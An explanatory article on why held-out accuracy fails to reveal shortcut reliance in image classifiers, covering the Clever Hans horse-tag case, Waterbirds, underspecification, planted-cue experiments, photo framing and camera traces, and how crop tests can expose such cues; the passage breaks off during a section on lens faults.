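# Why standard test sets miss shortcut reliance in image models, and how crop tests reveal it

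## Shortcuts, test sets and crops

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, using a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled photographs not used in its training. The score doesn't show which part of each photograph led to the answer, so a classifier can score well while relying on something that accompanies the object, such as the grass under a cow or a line of text in a corner. One way to detect this is a crop test, in which the researcher runs the classifier on selected pieces of photographs and checks whether its answers depend on the object.

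The best-known example of the problem is a horse classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, describes small patches of a picture by their edges, combines the descriptions into one long list of numbers and weighs those numbers for or against each class. The models were scored by average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that do not. Over all 20 classes, the network's mean average precision was 72.12%, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector model, but on horses the two were nearly level, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

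To explain these scores, the team computed heatmaps, in which the colour of each region shows its estimated contribution to the answer. For a horse photograph, the network's heatmap centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's centred on the lower left corner, where a small source tag gave the photographer's copyright. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had such a tag. The pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the people who assembled the benchmark had not noticed the pattern.

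The team then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse.

These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps, because an answer that changes when the tag is removed is much harder to explain unless the model relies on the tag. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark mostly on the dogs, with the watermark spread evenly over both animals, and with no watermark. They then applied five common heatmap methods, including the one from the horse study, to watermarked test pictures. In all three conditions, the watermarked area received roughly twice the importance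 of an average area, even when the training pictures had no watermarks. So a heatmap that highlights a tag does not show that the model relies on it.

The edits were demonstrations on example pictures, so they don't show how often the tag decided the answer. The tag cannot account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs lack it. When Lapuschkin's team grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four recurring bases for the answer "horse": a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The model used a mixture of rules, some of them about horses, but the benchmark score did not reveal this. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), who first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, concluded that for this class "test error does not predict well model quality".

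### Shortcut, object evidence and context

Researchers often call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed able to count in the years around 1900. Hans was in fact reading his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the more general term "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For crop tests, it helps to include the cause in the definition. A shortcut is then a decision rule that works on the benchmark because a cue accompanies the label there, and that fails where the two do not occur together. For the horse classifier, the cue is the tag and the shortcut is "answer horse if there is a tag".

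Object evidence is the part of the image that should determine the answer, such as the animal in a wildlife photograph or the lesion in a medical image. Context is everything else, including the background, other objects, marks, and traces left by the camera. People decide which parts count as object evidence based on the task. For example, grass is context when the task is to name farm animals, but it is object evidence when the task is to map vegetation.

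Using context is a problem only when the answer depends on it. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that human judgements suffer much less than models' do when those surroundings are missing. Some shortcuts are on the object itself. They also show a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. A rectangular crop cannot separate a cat's outline from its fur, so crop tests are mainly useful for cues outside the object.

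Newer models than those in the horse study also rely on shortcuts. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) starts from the observation that modern classifiers can reach high benchmark accuracy while relying on background or texture. heise online's *Smart Hans effect* reports that a team led by TU Berlin has also studied the Clever Hans effect in models that learn without labels.

### How a classifier gets its score

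Suppose a team shuffles 10,000 labelled photographs and sets 2,000 aside as a held-out test set. The team doesn't train its model on these images, but they come from the same collection as the training images.

The model uses the pixels of a photograph to compute one number per class, and its answer is the class with the highest number. To train the model, a program compares these numbers with the correct label for each of 8,000 photographs, computes a penalty for the error, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. The program goes through the photographs many times. The team then stops adjusting the parameters and runs the model on the 2,000 held-out photographs. If 1,800 answers match their labels, the accuracy is 90%.

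Whether 90% is good depends on how accurate guessing would be. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. If 1,400 of the 2,000 photographs show cats, a program that always answers "cat" gets 70% without using the images. The accuracy from always naming the most common class is called the majority baseline.

The held-out set is meant to catch overfitting, and it does this well. An overfitted model has in effect memorised its training pictures and fails on new ones. The held-out set misses shortcuts because a random split puts the cue in both the training and test sets, so a rule that exploits the cue in training also works in the test.

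The experiment by Clark and colleagues puts numbers on this. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs. In the version with the misleading cue, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested every model on held-out pictures of all three kinds:

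| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: evenly spread | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Evenly spread | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The model in the top row scores best on the first kind of test picture, so a team with only those pictures would have chosen it. On pictures where the watermark no longer goes with the animal, it is the worst of the three by a wide margin. The researchers knew which other test sets to build because they had planted the cue themselves. Someone with an ordinary photograph collection usually does not know whether there is a cue or what it is.

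### What a crop is

To run a crop test, a researcher picks a rectangle by its coordinates, copies the pixels inside it, resizes the copy to the model's input size (commonly 224 by 224 pixels) and runs the model on it as if it were a complete photograph. In a frozen-model test, a model trained on full images gets no further training on crops. A retrained test, which uses a new model trained only on crops, examines the dataset rather than the model.

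Resizing has side effects. Enlarging a square of 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 makes everything in it four times as wide and tall but adds no detail. A long, narrow rectangle has to be stretched into a square, which distorts it, or padded along its edges. The padding can itself become a cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found with their neural network, the model that had ignored the horse tag. They had padded its pictures to a square by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Padding the pictures differently changed its output strongly.

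Crops are also a routine part of training and scoring. For that same network, the researchers scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded it to a square, cut 227-by-227-pixel squares from the four corners and the centre, and added a mirror image of each, making ten versions per picture. These crops reveal little about shortcuts because each covers almost four fifths of the padded square and is placed without regard to the picture's content, so object and context mostly stay together.

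A crop probe is a test made of image regions chosen so that a shortcut and the intended rule predict different results. The choice can be adversarial, meaning that the researcher looks for a region on which the model fails. An adversarial crop differs from the better-known adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker flips the model's answer by making small, calculated changes to the pixel values, often too faint for a person to see. The crop leaves the pixels as the camera recorded them, apart from resizing, and a person can judge the right answer by looking at it. This makes it closer to ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images that several leading models consistently got wrong, which Geirhos and colleagues list among the useful tests of generalisation.

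The adversary in a perturbation attack has enormous freedom because it can change every pixel a little. Cropping allows less freedom, but a picture of 500 by 375 pixels still contains about 8.8 billion different rectangles, counting those one pixel wide. A single failure picked out of so many possible crops is weak evidence about how the model usually behaves.

### Three expectations

If a model decides by the object, its behaviour on crops should follow a pattern that can be written down before the test.

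**Without the object, accuracy should fall to chance.** A context-only crop contains context but no object evidence, such as the corner with the source tag or a patch of meadow beside the horse. If the model still names the right class for many such crops, clearly more often than the majority baseline, it is using something in the context that reveals the class. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might label a green, hilly landscape with no animal in it as a herd of grazing sheep. One such answer only suggests shortcut reliance, because a classifier that must choose from a fixed list returns some class for every input, so the test has to measure accuracy over many crops.

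An object-keeping crop still shows enough of the object for a person to name it, so the model's answer should stay right. For example, cutting the bottom strip off a tagged horse photograph would remove the tag, as Lapuschkin's team did by editing, and leave the horse. A model that recognises horses should still answer "horse". The Fisher vector model would probably fail on at least some of these crops, given what happened when the tag was edited out.

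An unchanged answer is not full clearance, however. Wang and Lu measure the effect of a cue as the drop in the model's score for its original answer when the cue is removed:

Δ = z(original image) − z(image without the cue)

Here z is the score for the class that the model named on the original image. Suppose "horse" scores 9 with the tag and 5 without it, while the runner-up class stays at 3. The answer is "horse" both times, but the tag supplied almost half the score, and removing it from a slightly harder photograph might have changed the answer. Recording the scores as well as the answers reveals this partial reliance.

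**When the cue and the object disagree, the model's answer should follow the object.** In a conflict image, the cue points to one class and the object to another, as in the sports car with the horse tag. Waterbirds, a benchmark that places birds on land or water backgrounds, has many such images. Its training pictures link the type of bird to the type of background, and its test set includes birds in the wrong surroundings. It remains in use, for instance in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026). A conflict image gives stronger evidence than an image with the cue missing, because following the cue and following the object predict different, specific answers. If a model calls a land bird on a lake a waterbird, a blurred or awkward crop is a less likely explanation than it would be for scattered, unrelated errors.

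Cropping alone cannot make a cue and an object conflict. It can select a region of a photograph where they already conflict, and it can change how much of the frame each fills, but it cannot put a lake behind a bird photographed in a forest. Researchers need unusual photographs or edited backgrounds to get such conflicts.

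## Why held-out accuracy cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

Most photograph collections contain a few conflict images, such as a cow on a beach. These images are rare in an ordinary test set, so a model that gets them all wrong loses only a few points of accuracy.

To calculate the loss, let r be the share of test images in which the cue agrees with the label, so that the cue alone would lead to the right answer. In the remaining share, 1 − r, the two conflict. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in these two groups, weighted by their size:

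accuracy = r × (accuracy where cue and label agree) + (1 − r) × (accuracy where they conflict)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The cue is the ground, and r is 0.95. A cue-only model answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. An object-based model recognises the animals regardless of the ground, but makes random errors on 5% of the images in each group.

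| | Right where cue and label agree | Right where they conflict | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only model | 1,900 of 1,900 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 95% |
| Object-based model | 1,805 of 1,900 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 95% |

The score combines two unknown accuracies, one on images where the cue agrees with the label (a fraction r of the test set) and one on the conflict images, where it doesn't. If r = 0.95, a model that scores 95% could have any accuracy on the conflict images from 0% to 100%, because one point of accuracy in the larger group offsets 19 points in the smaller one. A model with a score S above r must be right on at least (S − r)/(1 − r) of the conflict images, so a score of 97% would imply at least 40%. Such a model can't be following the cue alone, but it may still rely on it heavily, and nobody can calculate the bound without knowing r.

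A model that uses the shortcut can also have higher held-out accuracy than one that doesn't. Suppose the animal is easy to recognise in 90% of the images and too small or blurred to recognise in the other 10%, regardless of the ground. A model that uses only the animal has to guess on the unclear images, gets half of them right and scores 95%. A model that uses the animal where it is clear and the ground elsewhere scores 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 99.5%. On the conflict images, however, the first model scores 95% and the second 90%. A team that picks the model with the higher test score therefore picks the one that relies on the ground, as would have happened with the watermarked dogs.

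D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. The cue helps predict the labels in the collection, so a model needs it to get the best possible score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph does not contain, and the ink gave the model access to their judgement. The model loses that advantage in a clinic where it must classify a lesion before any doctor has marked it.

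### More test images, and sorted test images

A larger test set does not separate the cue-only model from the object-based one. The uncertainty of a measured accuracy a on n randomly drawn images is its standard error:

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

For a = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. With 100,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.07 points and the interval shrinks to about 94.9% to 95.1%. Both models have the same interval at every size. The extra images come from the same collection, with the same r, so they only make the estimate of the same average more precise. More training images of the same kind don't solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many cues that a model can exploit.

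What does help is to score the conflict images separately. D'Amour and colleagues call this a stratified evaluation: the tester chooses a feature, groups the test images by its value and computes the accuracy within each group. A test set of 1,000 images with r = 0.95 has 50 conflict images. The cue-only model gets none of them right and the object-based model gets 47 or 48, a difference far too large to be chance. (The two models also give different results on crops that leave out the animal.)

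Sorting out the conflict images matters even more when a model relies only partly on the shortcut. Suppose such a model is right on 80% of the conflict images and the object-based model is right on 95%. If the two are equally accurate on all other images, their overall scores differ by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points, about one standard error at n = 1,000. On the 50 conflict images alone, the difference is 15 points, and the standard error of the weaker model's accuracy is under 6 points. Additional images are therefore useful once the tester has sorted them.

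The Waterbirds benchmark is a real counterpart to the two models at 95%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds from photographs onto land and water backgrounds from other pictures. The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

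They trained some networks in the standard way, which minimises the average penalty over all images. They trained others with a method that minimises the penalty of whichever group currently has the highest one. For each network they measured the average accuracy on the training mix of groups and the accuracy on the group where it did worst:

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
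|---|---|---|
| Standard, run to the end | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group method, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Of the two networks whose training was stopped early, the standard one has an average accuracy 0.6 points higher but a worst-group accuracy 79 points lower. Its worst-group accuracy is 6.7%, far below the 50% that guessing would give with two classes, so its errors in that group were systematic.

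The network in the top row classified every training image correctly, but it misclassified 40% of new images from its worst group. It had evidently memorised the exceptions in its training set without learning a rule that covers new ones. The conflict images used for separate scoring therefore have to come from outside the training set, where there may be few of them.

Separate scoring also requires someone to know the cue. Sagawa and colleagues already knew about the background problem and used it to define the groups, and every training image came with a group label. Without such knowledge, finding a weak subset in the test results proves little, because any model's errors form a subset with 0% accuracy. Both models in the example make 50 errors in 1,000 images, and only the ground in those images distinguishes the models. The cue-only model's errors are exactly the images with the unusual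 ground, while the other model's errors are spread over both kinds. A person reading through the errors might notice this pattern for grass and sand, but would have little chance of noticing it if the cue were a faint trace left by a camera.

Photographs from a new source can reveal a shortcut only if the cue no longer correlates with the label there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* that some new question-answering test sets share the training data's shortcuts and reveal less about shortcut reliance than a simple test on the original collection.

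### Stars and moons

When r is 1, the test set has no conflict images, so no way of sorting it can separate the shortcut from the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of this by training a network to distinguish pictures of a white star from pictures of a white moon. In both the training and held-out pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right.

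At least three rules give the right answer on all these pictures:

- Use the shape, which is what a person would do.
- Count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
- Use the position.

To use the position rule, a model has to combine height and side, because the left half and the top half of the picture each contain both stars and moons. Even so, a standard network learned this rule. The network had three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before it. It did very well on the held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on pictures in which position no longer indicated the class.

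If stars and moons appear equally often in every corner, the position rule agrees with the label in half the pictures, so r is 0.5. A position-only model then scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%, the same as guessing. If a test set had stars only in the moons' corners and moons only in the stars' corners, r would be 0 and the model would score 0%.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. Of all possible rules, some solve the training pictures. Some of those also solve held-out pictures from the same source, and only some of these keep working when the source changes. The held-out test removes overfitted rules, but shape, pixel count and position all pass it. The network could not have learned from the training pictures that shape was the intended rule.

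Each alternative rule needs its own test. Randomising the sizes of the shapes would make the pixel-counting rule fail, but the position rule would still score 100% if the shapes stayed in the same corners. The network's design also affects which rule it can learn. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, which Geirhos and colleagues note would have prevented the position shortcut.

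### Underspecification

In the stars and moons example, the held-out test fails to distinguish three rules that a person can list. Nobody can list the rules for ordinary photographs, but researchers can check whether training leaves the choice between them open. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good held-out performance. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which model a team gets.

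The paper introduces the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. Under the standard equations, about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. Checking the fit to the early data more carefully would not help a forecaster choose between them.

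The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard ImageNet test, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between copies. The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a specific behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times the original spread. A copy's standard accuracy was little help in predicting its accuracy on the corrupted photographs, since none of the correlations between the two could be distinguished from zero.

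Even on the standard test, two copies with nearly the same score gave different answers for 16% of the photographs on average. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 51%.

The problem remained when the team repeated the experiment with 30 versions of a bigger network first trained on a much larger dataset. These scored 86.2% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. Their scores varied less than those of the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated photographs (a standard deviation of 0.8 points against 2.4), but more on photographs with altered contrast (1.9 points against 0.8).

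A medical example involves a cue closer to those in crop tests. The team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only random choices. The versions differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. For two versions, the team also compared predicted probabilities with actual disease rates. The results were almost identical for both versions on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. This evidence is weaker than the ImageNet result because only 287 images came from the new camera type.

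The team's experiments with language models test for a specific shortcut, whereas pixelation and a new camera test only whether behaviour varies, not which cue a model uses. The team trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. All versions' ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The team then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women, and compared this with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so reliance on the gender shortcut depended heavily on the random seed.

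*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) finds the same problem across two network designs, ResNet and SWAG, on a task about glasses. Both classifiers reach strong accuracy, but they rely on different features, including different irrelevant ones. The paper also cautions that weak classifiers, such as a poor model for dog breeds, often make errors because they have learned too little or confuse similar classes. An error by such a model on an unusual picture is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut.

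With underspecification, a model that uses the intended rule may score as well on the held-out test as one that uses a shortcut, so the team can't use the score to choose between them. This differs from the structural failure of the skin-cancer classifier, where a model without the shortcut would have scored lower. Underspecification is the more hopeful case because the team may already have trained a better model, which it can find with a stress test.

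### Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can control r by adding a cue themselves. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this design in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*. They trained networks to separate two classes at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and covered all 45 pairs. They planted a cue in 30% of the training images of each class. In one version, the cue was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In another, it was a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, different for each class.

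They then tested the networks on three sets of new images. In the congruent set, every image had the cue of its own class. In the incongruent set, every image had the cue of the other class. The neutral set had no cues. Averaged over ten runs per pair, accuracy was very high on the congruent images and low on the incongruent ones.

The line was absent from 70% of the training pictures, so the networks also had to learn something about the objects. They did well on the neutral images. But when the line pointed to a different class from the object, the networks often followed the line. A test that only leaves out the cue would have missed most of this reliance.

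The same team reports results for handwritten digits, with each digit class in its own colour. A network trained on the coloured digits scored 99.90% on new coloured digits and 38.41% on ordinary ones. A network of the same design, trained on ordinary digits, scored 96.91% on coloured ones, so the digits were still readable in colour. Accuracy across the ten training runs on coloured digits had a standard deviation of 0.11 points on coloured digits and 12.82 points on ordinary ones, which is also an example of underspecification.

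A large drop without the cue can also have another cause. In another experiment, the team gave each of 200 classes its own artistic style. The network scored 88.0% on new stylised pictures and 0.50% on ordinary ones, which is the level of guessing. But a network trained on ordinary pictures also failed on the stylised ones, scoring 2.21%, although it had never had a style cue to rely on. Stylised and ordinary pictures look so different that unfamiliarity alone can cause much of the drop.

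Dagaev and colleagues also propose a warning sign for when the cue is unknown. They train a second model that is too simple to learn much about objects. If it scores nearly as well as the large network, the dataset may contain a shortcut. On the coloured digits, the simple model was only 2.86 points behind. However, a small gap can also mean that the task is easy, and the simple model was already within 9 points on ordinary digits. The comparison also describes the dataset, so it cannot show that a particular network uses the cue.

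#### Comparisons since 2025

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. They used four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10) and added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to each training picture, at a position that depended on the class. They then tested each network on one test set with the squares and one without.

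Accuracy was nearly perfect on all four datasets when the squares were present and much lower when they were absent. The drop was largest for the transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks, and it grew with larger learning rates.

This ranking may not hold for other cues, because the square's position gave the class and convolutional networks are poorly suited to using position, as the star-and-moon example showed. A follow-up under the same title by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) tested transformers without the component that encodes each patch's position. According to its results section, these transformers came much closer to the convolutional networks, but according to its abstract, they ignore the real image content most. The comparison therefore supports the general finding about held-out accuracy better than any ranking of designs. It also has no conflict images, so it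 does not show how often a misplaced square would override the object.

Other experiments vary the strength of the link between cue and class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10. As the share rose, the networks became less accurate on dogs without the patch and on ships with it.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over every CIFAR-10 picture, with one texture per class, and varied how often the texture matched the object in training. They used six existing networks to convert the pictures into lists of numbers, and used the raw pixels as a seventh version. For each of the seven, they trained only a simple final classifier. They then tested it on pictures with the matching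 texture and on pictures with another class's texture.

In the last column of the table below, the formula converts their results into accuracy on a held-out set with the same mix of matching and conflicting pictures as the training set.

| Training pictures with matching texture | Accuracy, matching texture | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Answers that follow the conflicting texture | Held-out accuracy (calculated) |
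|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 57% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 67% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 80% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 100% |

Held-out accuracy rises from 57% to 100% while recognition of the object against a conflicting texture falls from 56.9% to 11.4%. A team with only the held-out score would see steady improvement.

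Park and colleagues also found pairs of classifiers with almost equal scores. In one pair, both classifiers used the same vision transformer and scored 89.4% and 89.1% on pictures with the matching texture. The first was trained on pictures whose texture matched half the time, and the second on degraded pictures whose texture always matched. On conflict pictures, the first scored 72.5% and the second 3.7%.

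When the team trained whole networks, some came to behave just like the cue-only model in the cow-and-camel example. These networks first learned from pictures whose texture did not predict the class, and they then classified 30.5% of the conflict pictures correctly. The team continued training them on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the class. After one pass through those pictures, accuracy on the conflict pictures was 4.7%. After 48 passes it was zero, and every answer followed the texture.

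Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to such artificial overlays, and a natural cue may be fainter or less regular. With a weaker overlay, the classifiers from the last row of the table were right on 28.2% of the conflict pictures instead of 11.4%. The overlay also covers the object itself, so a crop test cannot separate the two.

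## How usable cues come to lie outside the object

In ordinary photographs, many cues lie outside the object, where a crop can isolate them. A classifier learns to use these cues because its training labels don't mark where the object is. The label "horse" applies to the whole photograph, so using any region that helps predict "horse" reduces the training loss.

The design of many networks makes this easy. Near its end, a typical convolutional network has a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers describing the part of the picture around it. The network averages these lists and computes the class scores from the average. Because the last step is a weighted sum, the result is the same as if the network scored each position separately and then took the mean:

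z = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

Here z is the score for a class and sᵢ is the score for that class at position i. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) used this property to read a large network's scores at 15 by 15 positions. Suppose a horse covers half the positions, each scoring 8 for "horse", and the meadow positions score 2 each. Then z is 5, and the meadow contributes 1 of it. If the meadow positions scored 6, z would be 7 and the meadow would contribute 3. In practice the split is less exact, because each position's score also depends on the pixels around it.

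### Framing

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured this habit in ImageNet, using the boxes that people had drawn around the objects. In most classes the boxes are close to the centre of the picture, and their centres rarely lie in a corner. On average the boxes fill about half the picture, so the objects themselves fill less than half, because a box includes some background around the object's outline.

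This habit makes the location of the context fairly predictable, so a small crop from a corner will often contain only context. The tester still has to check the crops, because a large object can reach into a corner.

To find out how much position and size matter, the team cut each object out along its box and used an inpainting program, which invents plausible background, to fill the hole. They then pasted a resized copy of the object in the centre or the top right corner, either on its own filled-in background or on a randomly chosen one. The best of the five existing networks they tested was ConvNeXt-Base, which scored 85.9% on the original pictures. Its results on the edited ones were:

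| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

Moving the smallest objects from the centre to the corner lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, while changing their background lowered scores by 35 to 39. For the largest objects, changing the background lowered scores by only 12 to 16 points. The background therefore matters most when the object is small. Some of the loss may come from the pasting itself, since each pasted box includes a rim of its old background, which looks more out of place on a new one.

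Much of the weakness seems to come from the training pictures. The team further trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations in the table. Its accuracy on the hardest combination, a small object in the corner of a random background, rose from 7% to 54%. Part of that gain probably came from familiarity with pasted rectangles.

The link between framing and background reliance is weaker when whole classes are compared. Models tended to recognise classes with small or off-centre objects more easily than other classes after the object was painted out, but Fatima and colleagues describe the correlation as rather weak. Some classes are harder to recognise than others regardless of how their objects are framed.

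#### The centre crop at test time

The usual test procedure preserves the photographers' habit. The tester shrinks each picture until its shorter side is, for example, 256 pixels, then gives the model only the central square of 224 by 224 pixels.

Suppose a picture measures 500 by 375 pixels, and the object's bounding box is centred, with the same shape as the picture and half its area. The picture is shrunk to 341 by 256 pixels, and the central square crop keeps about 57% of it. The box now fills 81% of the crop, so context has fallen from half of the picture to about a fifth of the model's input. The test score therefore mostly measures performance on large, central objects, for which a model needs context least. In the zoom experiments that Fatima and colleagues cite, accuracy was highest for the central crop even on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

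The centre crop can also remove a cue from test images by cutting off the corners, where a model may have seen a source tag during training. A probe that examines only the central square would miss that tag too.

### Traces of cameras and processing

Some cues come from the equipment rather than the scene. Suppose a hospital examines most of its cancer patients with one scanner and most other patients with another. Any trace that identifies the scanner then helps predict the diagnosis, and that trace may appear in the empty margin of the image as well as in the tissue.

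Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files included camera data. They blanked out the central 95% of each picture so that the camera could not be identified from the subject. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, this leaves a border about three pixels wide.

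The team then trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from an encoder's output, and tested it on pictures by other photographers. With nine manufacturers, random guessing is right 11% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every encoder trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, and 30% for some of them. It never exceeded 30% for self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions.

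This shows that the information is present in the encoder's output, but not that it affects recognition. To test whether it does, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture of a pair, each encoder had to find the other in a collection. All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given picture. One fell from near-perfect results to below 85%.

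#### Where the sensitivity comes from

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that encoders learn the traces left by equipment and processing because both correlate with subject matter in the training data. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Between class and JPEG compression settings, it was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks of four designs were more sensitive to these traces when trained on ImageNet-21k, though the training recipes also differed slightly.

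Camera settings also vary with the subject. In about 40 million captioned web pictures from the LAION collection, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

To test the explanation directly, researchers recompressed ImageNet using 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied how often a training picture had its class's setting rather than a random one. About 45 classes shared each setting, so the setting alone could identify the correct class for only 2.2% of the pictures and was useful only in combination with the picture's content.

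ResNet-50 networks trained on these pictures still used the compression cue. As the association grew stronger, their accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme. On the original test pictures, their accuracy fell significantly when the association was strong, but not noticeably when it was weak. The networks also became better at encoding traces that the team had not manipulated, such as resizing and the camera's manufacturer.

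The effect is much smaller without a planted association. The team used a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet to classify each test picture by its most similar training pictures. Accuracy differed by 2.7 points depending on whether training pictures of the right class or of the wrong classes shared the test picture's JPEG setting. For resizing, the difference was 4.2 points. When the team added colour changes, blur and conversion to grey to the training, the gaps fell to 1.4 and 1.8 points, and ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%. Natural processing traces may therefore change few answers in a typical test, though they could matter more in a collection where each class comes from its own source.

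Compression and camera traces can cover the whole picture, including the object. A context-only crop can reveal them, but cutting away the background leaves the traces on the object, whereas it would remove a source tag. Resizing a crop may also weaken or change the traces.

#### Lens faults and position

Other traces depend on their position in the picture. Many lenses darken a photograph slightly towards its edges, which is called vignetting. They also focus colours at slightly different points, which produces green or purple fringes along edges in the scene. The direction and width of these fringes depend on their position relative to the centre of the lens.

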